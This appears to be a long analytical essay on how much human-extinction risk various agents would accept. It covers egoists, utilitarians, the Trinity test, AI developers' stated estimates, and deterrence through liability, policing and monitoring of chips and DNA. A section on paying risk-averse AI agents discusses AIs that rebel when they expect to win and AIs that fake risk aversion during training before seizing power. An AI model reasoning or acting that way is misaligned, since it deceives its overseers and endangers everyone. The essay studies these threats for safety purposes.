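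A total utilitarian, who wants to maximise the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel, could accept more risk than an egoist. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 1,000 years, and a successful project would let it last a billion equally good years. Success would be worth a million times as much as the alternative, so a total utilitarian with only one chance would accept an extinction risk of up to 99.9999%. An egoist who stood to gain 1,400 years of life would accept up to 97.1%.

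When waiting is possible, the same view implies extreme caution, because a century's delay loses only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts Bostrom's past argument that people with this view should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. An existential risk threatens extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

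*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that reducing extinction risk should not be altruists' only priority. In its example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither the government nor extinction is worth 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. An altruist could therefore prefer to live with the 1% risk, and would make the same choice at any risk below 5%.

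The AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) warns that such views could endanger humanity because they are common at AI companies. If AI systems can feel, and can produce more happiness than people from the same resources, total utilitarianism seems to favour giving them the resources. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control. Utilitarian employees might then release AI systems that share their values, accepting some risk of human extinction for the sake of a much happier universe.

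The essay cites estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley, that about 10% of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally better, and that another 5% would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Much of the essay's other evidence is that people at AI companies have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but these ties show little about what risks they would take. The essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

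Participants in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* point out that effective altruists are unusually worried about extinction. A utilitarian may want humans to stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing, might suffer, or might build a bad future. Even someone who wants a universe full of happy AI systems has to make sure they pursue happiness, because an AI that escapes control may pursue something worthless. Another participant answers that an uncontrolled AI could still be very good at making itself happy.

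Much of this dispute is about how to value a future in which AI systems replace people. Suppose the future humanity expects is worth 1, and a project could raise this to 1.2. If extinction is worth 0, the highest acceptable risk is 16.7%. If AI systems outlive us and their future is worth 0.9, the acceptable risk rises to 66.7%, and if their future is worth −1, it falls to 9.1%. Some utilitarians argue that caring more about human survival than about total wellbeing is just a bias towards our own species. Even if they are right, nobody knows how much an AI future would be worth, which is a good reason for a utilitarian to wait.

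The essay instead recommends Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Critics reply that the theory could excuse nationalism or racism, and that one of its own calculations gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. They also argue that an unwelcome conclusion is not enough reason to reject impartiality, since slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

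An altruist can avoid the most extreme gambles by putting a ceiling on the value of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy people who live in freedom and peace, and takes the view that no chance of a better future would justify trading that world for a 99.9% risk of extinction. But it also takes the view that the badness of a future has no limit. If only goodness has a ceiling, a tiny chance of a vast and miserable future could make extinction seem preferable, much as it does for Pettigrew's risk-averse donor.

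### Why self-interest can favour caution

An egoist won't sacrifice itself for a better universe. Most people also seem to want an extremely long life less than the simple models assume. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that in informal polls, people were generally unwilling to take a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. It notes that their reluctance may partly reflect a desire not to die, but that desire would also affect a real decision.

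Young, healthy egoists can be almost as patient as the planner, who launches at a risk of 1%. In the waiting model, an egoist with a 0.07% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and a 0.1% chance of dying in a catastrophe would launch at 1.7%.

Even an older egoist should hesitate if more careful people are working on the same technology. Suppose that a responsible group will launch it in twenty years with a 1% risk and share the benefits with everyone. Someone with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying has a 60% chance of living to enjoy them. If they care only about reaching the much longer life, they should refuse to launch now at any risk above 40%, and the healthy young person should refuse at any risk above about 4%. Both thresholds assume that they trust the group to succeed and to include them.

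## What have people facing such choices said and done?

Few people have had to decide whether to risk everyone's lives. The best-documented case is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people at AI companies say they face such a choice now.

### The first atomic bomb

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can in principle react to form oxygen and carbon, releasing energy. If that energy set off more reactions nearby, the fire might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern.

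The physicist Hans Bethe looked at the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview, which Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain of this before the Trinity test in July 1945. He worried only that the bomb would fail, because he had helped to design one of its parts.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They found that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions supplied, even if nitrogen were far more reactive than they expected. But they mentioned a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

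Häggström takes this caveat as a sign that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. The dates weaken his argument, because the report appeared the year after the test, and Bethe remembered earlier calculations settling the question. Not everyone was as sure as Bethe, who said that Compton never saw his calculations and kept worrying. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, recorded that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Even Bethe (1946), in an article for the public, called concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken".

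### Three in a million

The Trinity risk of 3 in 1,000,000 used in the 2009 argument comes from a 1959 magazine feature in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

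There are good reasons to doubt this story. The science writer Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Compton's words in the feature match his 1956 memoir almost exactly, and wonders how much of the interview really took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. The number has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

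Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Suppose that he did set the limit at three in a million, that extinction has a utility of 0, and that giving up the bomb would have made a Nazi victory certain. Then he thought life under the Nazis was only 0.0003% worse than life in a free world. That could make sense for someone who cared about all future generations and expected Nazi rule to be brief by comparison. Such a person is nearly the opposite of an egoist who would risk everyone's life for power.

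### The decision to go ahead

Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test, so fear of a Nazi bomb can't explain the final decision. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes more practical reasons. Most of the scientists didn't trust the complicated new design without a full test, and they didn't want its first trial to be over enemy territory, where a failed bomb would give the enemy its plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

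The organisers did take some dangers seriously. They kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready in case they had to evacuate people living nearby. When it rained on the night of the test, they feared the rain would bring down dangerous amounts of radioactive material, so they delayed the test from 4:00 to 5:30 in the morning, although more people would then be awake to see the secret explosion. By contrast, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world.

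Some of the scientists also took large risks with their own lives. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, spent most of a night repairing faulty blocks of explosive with a dental drill. He later remarked that if fifty pounds of explosive goes off in your lap, you won't know it, and said he hadn't wanted to ask anyone else to do an untried job. We can therefore infer little from his attitude to his own death about whether he would have gambled with other people's lives.

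Trinity shows that a small group could decide, without asking anyone else, to do something that some of its members had once feared might end the world. But the physicists who understood the problem best thought there was no substantial risk, so the test isn't evidence that the group would have accepted one.

Hitler heard about the same danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure Speer that a chain reaction would stop. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" to hear that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. The acceptable-risk formula predicts this reaction from someone who already has most of what he wants. His reaction is weak evidence, though, since Germany gave up on the bomb mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish it in time.

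### What AI developers say in public

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

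Other developers have given similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that many people survive. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about the probability of extinction within a year of human-level AI.

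Answers as vague as Legg's are hard to treat as measurements. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate the risk. A frightening forecast makes a company's product sound powerful, and some people dismissed Hubinger's comments as marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But Coxon said that executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private.

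Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his beliefs than a forecast would be, because it cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, but he needed to stay six to receive any of his shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still gains if the industry prospers.

By November, the worry had spread well beyond a few researchers. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models that the companies had struggled to control in tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others believed the problem could be fixed, according to the summary of the story in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might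 hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

### Forecasting a risk and accepting it

When a developer forecasts a 20% chance of extinction, the forecast covers everything that might happen, including what rival companies do. The developer's own decision may change the risk only slightly, so the developer hasn't necessarily accepted a 20% risk in exchange for some prize.

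Suppose someone believes that the chance of extinction is 20% if their company stops and 21% if it continues. Let U be their utility from surviving if the company continues, u their utility from surviving if it stops, and zero their utility from extinction. Continuing is then worth it to them if 0.79U > 0.80u, which means it has to make surviving only about 1.3% better for them. If they think their company is more careful than its rivals, so that continuing lowers the risk to 19%, continuing is worth it even without any personal gain.

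Even if the alternative were a world with no risk, accepting a 20% chance of extinction would require a utility ratio of only 1.25. Someone with tightly bounded utility could accept that risk for a somewhat better life. The risk figures developers have given publicly therefore don't support the claim that they value power enormously more than ordinary life.

### Second-hand stories

The stories closest to the egoist's gamble are hearsay. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against the AI race, described a private conversation with a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. The co-founder reportedly said he would "clearly accelerate" when offered an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies.

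Harris didn't name the man and was repeating what he had heard. The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, said that a friend had told him almost the same story about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Both men may have heard about the same conversation, so Bartlett's story may not be independent evidence. There is also no way to know whether the co-founder had thought about the question or was just being flippant.

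Harris also read out a friend's impression of interviews with senior people in the industry. The friend thought they found it thrilling to start a fire and, feeling they would "die either way", preferred to light it and see what happened. Harris added that some of them hope AI will let them live forever. In the models of longer life, these motives make a high risk attractive. But this is one person's summary of what several unnamed people meant, so we can't infer from it how much risk any of them would accept.

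Harris suggests that a developer might also be motivated by pride in having created humanity's successor, even if it killed everyone. In the formula, this would raise the utility of extinction above zero. Suppose success is worth 2, ordinary life 1, and extinction with a successor 0.5. The highest acceptable risk is then (2 − 1)/(2 − 0.5), or 67%, compared with 50% if extinction is worth 0.

Some first-hand evidence suggests that people in the field hold views like this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by rewarding it, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems took over and killed us all. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book warning about superintelligence, quotes Sutton and retells a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Neither Sutton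 nor Page was talking about personal gain, and an egoist would not benefit from AI successors once he was dead.

Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing double or nothing with the Earth. This is still the clearest first-hand acceptance of a high risk, but his stated motive was altruistic.

### Why they might carry on

Developers most often cite rivalry as their reason for continuing. The researcher Marks told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, even though senior employees are the most worried. The industry's history supports this explanation. Häggström recounts that the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each group believed the world would be safer if it built advanced AI first, which is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium".

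Recent events also give developers reason to think that holding back achieves little if their rivals don't. In early 2026, the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's models after a dispute over how the military could use them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports. The dispute wasn't about extinction, but developers weighing that risk face the same incentive.

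Some people go further and treat the development of AI as inevitable. Musk said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI for years, until he realised that it was happening with or without him. He could be "a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to participate. He also said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Such curiosity is a much smaller selfish motive than a wish to rule the world, but it is enough for someone who believes that their choice makes no difference to the risk.

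Many developers may also be too optimistic about their own abilities. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares them to contractors who promise that their first bridge will probably be finished on time. Structural engineers aim for a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of a bridge seriously failing in fifty years, whereas AI researchers calmly discuss a 10% or higher chance of catastrophe. The essay suggests that people in the field have grown used to these numbers, and that some don't really believe them. They may accept the arguments in the abstract without picturing their own families dead.

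This last explanation is plausible but hard to test. The people who offer it are guessing at what others think, and they campaign against the technology. They make a stronger point about who ends up in charge. OpenAI was founded in 2015 by people who had persuaded themselves that superintelligence would turn out all right, rather than by people who thought controlling it would be very difficult. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic people are the ones who act, even if nobody involved is unusually selfish.

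Offering every company a credible agreement to slow down could help distinguish rivalry from a desire for personal power. Someone driven by rivalry should accept, while someone who wants sole control should look for a way around it. Some leaders say they want limits. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, but added that this didn't mean halting training. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" across the industry in November, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. These statements fit the rivalry explanation better, but they are easy to make, and limits can also protect whichever company is ahead.

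### The Faust parameter

Aaronson has been unusually explicit about the risk he would accept, giving his Faust parameter as 2%. Häggström, who reports this figure, declines to give his own, saying only that his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

Häggström explains why even a tiny risk deserves attention. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future are also counted, the average rises to ten billion. He doesn't treat either calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle small chances of enormous losses. He also thinks it is unnecessary to argue about people a million years from now if AI might kill everyone alive today by 2030.

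His most useful warning is that repeated risks add up. If a company accepts a 2% risk for one model, it will presumably accept the same risk for the next, and its competitors will too. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity has survived is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. To keep the total risk below 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on whether a certain kind of AI is dangerous, each safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe, although a more capable model may be dangerous in new ways. Aaronson avoids the problem because his 2% applies to AI development as a whole, but a company would be making a serious mistake if it applied that figure to each of its products.

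The table converts these statements into utility ratios. The last column gives the smallest ratio that would justify each risk if refusing it meant no risk at all.

| Case | Risk of extinction | Smallest utility ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 0.0003% | 1.000003 |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 1.02 |
| The co-founder in Harris's story | 20% | 1.25 |
| One round of Bankman-Fried's game | 49% | 1.96 |
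| Ten rounds of Bankman-Fried's game | 99.9% | 840 |

Only the last case has odds close to those in the extinction argument, and it is also the one in which the player gains nothing for himself.

### Whose consent?

Harris objects that six people are making a decision for eight billion who never agreed to it. Häggström agrees but thinks the problem is hard to fix. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction that others take. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent if people can't opt out of it.

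Häggström proposes instead that developers seek democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. He thinks they would need this consent even if they could rule out extinction, because success would transform work and most of society. He cites polls suggesting that a majority in Western countries want to slow down AI development.

A vote would be much better than a private decision, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Old or ill voters may have good reason to accept a risk that healthy young people should refuse. If the old are in the majority, they could vote to risk the lives of the young, and small children would have no vote.

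### What surveys can tell us

There is no direct evidence of how much extinction risk ordinary people would accept for a very large benefit. Surveys tend to measure how likely people think a disaster is, or whether they want the technology. For example, 21 people questioned at a machine-learning conference in 2025 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but that doesn't show what chance they would accept.

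A series of paid online polls of Americans comes a little closer. Each had a few hundred respondents and was weighted to match the census. In one, about 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time, 14% said they would not, and the rest were unsure. In another, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one.

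Neither question includes a trade-off, since the first offers a very long life at no risk and the second doesn't specify what people would get in return. The polls also suggest that wanting to live forever doesn't make people willing to do much about it. Only 27% favoured having their bodies preserved after death, even if doctors could revive them a few decades later to live forever.

Studies that include a risk of death mostly concern one person at a time, and their results vary widely. Respondents in the seizure study accepted a 66% risk, while about half of those in the pill experiment refused a risk of one in a billion. The answers depend so much on the question that none of them would be a safe guide to a real decision about extinction.

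A better survey would ask respondents for the highest risk of death they would accept for the same prize, once if only they would die and once if everyone would. A pure egoist would give the same answer both times. For other respondents, the gap between the two answers would show how much other people's lives matter to them. But even a good survey of the public might miss the people who matter most, the few who would accept a very high risk. If one person in 10,000 would accept a 97% risk of extinction, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of including none of them.

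## Can penalties, incentives and monitoring stop such agents?

Governments can't tell in advance which few people would accept a 97% risk of extinction, but they can try to make the gamble less attractive or stop people from taking it. Threatening to punish them works badly here, because someone must still be able to carry out the punishment afterwards.

### Why punishment comes too late

The agent goes ahead when (1 − p)U > u, where p is the risk of extinction, U is the utility of success and u is the utility of the status quo. A punishment can deter it only by making success or extinction worse for it. After success, the agent is too powerful for anyone to punish, and after extinction, neither the agent nor a court exists. The threat of punishment, however harsh, therefore does not change the acceptable-risk threshold, which is 97.1% when U is 35 times u.

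Punishment can deter the agent if the project may fail harmlessly. Suppose the chance of success is 2%, of extinction 8% and of harmless failure 90%, with the status quo worth 1 and success worth 35. Without a penalty, the project is worth 0.02 × 35 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6, so the agent accepts. It would refuse if the penalty for a failed attempt took away more than two-thirds of the value of its ordinary life.

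Even the threat of certain execution has a limited effect. It makes a harmless failure as bad for the agent as extinction, which raises the minimum chance of success the agent needs from 1 in 350 to 1 in 35. An agent with a 5% chance of success would still go ahead. The police would also have to find out about the failed attempt, and a project that fails quietly may leave little evidence.

### Suing over a near miss

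Civil liability has the same gap. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that courts can't enforce damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or destroys the legal system. He proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident happens.

In his example, a company's AI runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using this AI also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. It awards each victim an extra $20 million, so the company pays for the risk before any such catastrophe happens.

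Damages become unmanageably large when the possible catastrophe is extinction. At $10 million per life, a 0.2% risk of extinction would call for damages of $160 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover, which equals the expected cost of a 1 in 4 million risk of extinction. A company with no more than this to lose would bear only part of the expected cost of any larger risk.

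Weil acknowledges that his scheme fails if warnings are unlikely to precede a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he adds that developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and that governments are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to money. An egoist who expects to end up either nearly omnipotent or dead has even less reason to fear having to pay damages.

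Compulsory insurance would help more, because the company has to pay before it launches anything. Under Weil's version, a developer can't deploy a system unless an insurer agrees to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a model from nuclear power, in which operators must carry insurance and are liable for accidents regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit. Weil rejects the limit because it leaves the public to bear the worst risks.

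Governments could also act as the insurer and charge developers in advance, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes. No government could pay out after extinction either, so for that risk the charge can only discourage dangerous projects. All of these schemes can influence a company that operates openly and needs investors, but someone working in secret won't buy insurance.

### Catching the agent before it launches

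A penalty for preparing the project has a much better chance of working, since the authorities still exist and the agent is not yet powerful. Suppose that they have a probability d of arresting the agent before it can launch, and that arrest costs it everything it values in ordinary life. It then goes ahead only if

(1 − d)(1 − p)U > u.

The table shows the chance of arrest needed to deter two agents with different utility ratios.

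| Risk of extinction from launching | Chance of arrest needed, ratio of 35 | Chance of arrest needed, ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.8% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 71.4% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

At a ratio of 35, a 97% risk of extinction is barely worth taking for an agent, so even a small chance of arrest would deter it. The same agent would give up a project with a 10% risk only if arrest were nearly certain. Policing can still help without deterring anyone, because arresting 80% of such agents before they launch prevents 80% of the launches.

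However, the threat of arrest can make things worse if the agent is already able to launch, because it gives them a reason to launch sooner. In the earlier model of waiting, a selfish person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying launches once the risk has fallen to 20%. If they also face a 10% yearly chance of arrest while they wait, they launch at a risk of 0.125/0.225, or 56%. Starting from a 50% risk, they would launch immediately instead of waiting nine years. The authorities should therefore concentrate on the early steps, such as acquiring equipment, when the agent has nothing ready to launch.

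### A better life or a share of the gains

Another approach is to give the agent more to lose. It will refuse a risk p if its ordinary life is worth more than (1 − p)U. An agent with a ratio of 35 would refuse a 90% risk if its life became more than 3.5 times as good, but would refuse a 50% risk only if its life became more than 17.5 times as good. Better health and more money might therefore lead someone with modest wants to refuse the deadliest gambles. They would barely affect an agent with a ratio of 1,000, whose threshold would fall only from 99.9% to 99.65% if its life became 3.5 times as good.

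A promised share of the gains from a safe project could be worth far more to an agent than any ordinary improvement, but its effect depends as much on whether the agent believes the promise as on the size of the share. Suppose the status quo is worth 1, a share 20 and sole control 35. An agent certain to receive the share would refuse any risk above 43%. That limit rises to 70% if the agent sees only a 50% chance of receiving the share, and to 92% if it sees a 10% chance.

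Once someone has near-absolute power, they are hard to punish and nobody can hold them to a contract, so a developer's promise to share the world after winning is worth little. A better arrangement would give people their shares, and the means to defend them, before any one party gains that much power. Offering a share to everyone also avoids rewarding people who threaten to do something dangerous.

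Even a believable offer would not deter someone who wants to rule rather than just be rich. It would also do little to deter people who expect to die before they receive their share. Someone with a 20% yearly chance of dying has about an 11% chance of living another ten years. If the share took ten years to arrive, that person would still accept a risk of up to about 91% at the utilities above.

### AI agents that settle for a small wage

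Developers have some influence over what an AI agent wants, whereas nobody can choose a human being's utility function. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI agents so that the value they place on extra resources falls quickly as they gain more. If such an AI turned out to have unintended goals, its developers could pay it to cooperate instead of rebelling.

Their main example has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1 and gets most of the way there within a few hundred dollars. Suppose that the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. Rebellion then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

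0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

An offer of $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage, at a discount rate of 10% a year. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of the universe on the same terms. By the earlier rule for utility ceilings, an AI certain of its $394 already has 98% of the utility it could ever have, so it would refuse any project with more than a 2% risk of destroying it.

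This kind of utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, which means the AI's attitude to a gamble over a given number of dollars doesn't depend on how rich it already is. It therefore doesn't become more willing to take risks as its savings grow, and trainers can check its choices without knowing what else it owns.

An AI's utility can also flatten too early. An AI that wanted almost nothing beyond its first few dollars would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill think developers have a lot of room for error if utility flattens too slowly instead. An AI whose utility flattened 10,000 times more slowly would need an offer of $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for a superintelligence's work.

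Thornley and MacAskill argue that a clever AI need not abandon these preferences, even though it seems absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. They reply that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades. Repeating a gamble many times doesn't make it more attractive to this kind of agent either. They also argue that if the AI trusts its developers more than it trusts a criminal, the criminal can't outbid the developers even by offering everything.

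Payment would fail to move several kinds of AI:

- An AI that is more confident of winning than of receiving its wage will rebel, whatever the wage. Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with weaker systems before any AI reaches that point.
- An ambitious AI might pretend to be risk-averse during training and drop the pretence once it had a real chance of taking over.
- An AI that cares about everyone's welfare, and is very averse to risk, might try to end humanity to rule out an even worse future, much like Pettigrew's cautious donor. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining risk aversion with the sole aim of maximising welfare.

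The design also would not stop a human egoist who owns the AI. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an employer could pay a risk-averse AI in a way that makes it take bold risks with the employer's money, as hedge funds do with their traders. An egoist owner could use the same method to make the AI carry out a gamble with everyone's lives.

Early experiments show that developers can train models to be risk-averse, but not yet reliably. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained a small language model on low-stakes gambles and then tested it with astronomically large prizes (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026). The untrained model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, and other methods reached 39% to 52%. A model that cooperates 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating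 in all of ten independent opportunities to rebel.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave as if they had a written description of a risk-averse character in front of them. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. But the older methods did as well or better on the two Gemma models, and one Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards after training. The choices involved imaginary money, so they are only weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave if it could take over.

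### The urn of inventions

No incentive will sway everyone, so monitoring for dangerous projects is meant to catch the people whom incentives miss. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black one more through luck than wisdom.

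Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics wouldn't keep the secret for long, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

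The danger comes partly from a small group called the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. If they are one in a million, there are about 8,000 of them. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and police reportedly found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people.

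Nielsen argues that tracking people who want to destroy the world isn't enough, since many more people want to dominate others. An egoist doesn't want to destroy the world, because it wants to survive and would much prefer a safe route to power. The threat of prison doesn't deter a doomsday cultist who doesn't mind being punished, or an egoist who expects either to win or to be dead.

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would solve the problem. Doubling their altruism from 1% to 2%, on the scale he uses, would help only if the private benefit of using the destructive technology fell between those two figures. He argues that a general solution would need both preventive policing, so that states could stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance, to stop states from racing each other or refusing to police their own territory. If one person could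 start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone.

In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that this might cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He presents it as something a sufficiently vulnerable world might need, and doesn't recommend building it now. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving us towards such a world and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

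### Watching chips and DNA

Most dangerous projects need more than common items such as glass and a battery, so authorities could monitor specialised equipment instead of the whole population. Building an advanced AI currently takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from only a few suppliers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to find and track these chips.

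Intelligence agencies and police would trace chip sales, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use and inspect suspicious sites. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing AI systems or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

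The limit of 16 would make secret training slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft agreement allows for training an AI. A hundred hidden sites of that size, using around $50 million worth of chips, could reach that total in about two weeks if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would be slower, and the traffic between them might reveal them. Scher and colleagues admit that better algorithms could make the limits obsolete, and that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

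In biology, laboratories often order synthetic DNA from companies, which can act as a similar checkpoint by checking the customer's identity and comparing the order with the genes of known pathogens. Someone could try to avoid these checks by splitting an order between companies, designing an unfamiliar sequence or buying a machine to make the DNA themselves. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone, so nobody needs their own machine. He also suggests background checks for people working in some kinds of laboratory.

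### Watching developers from the inside

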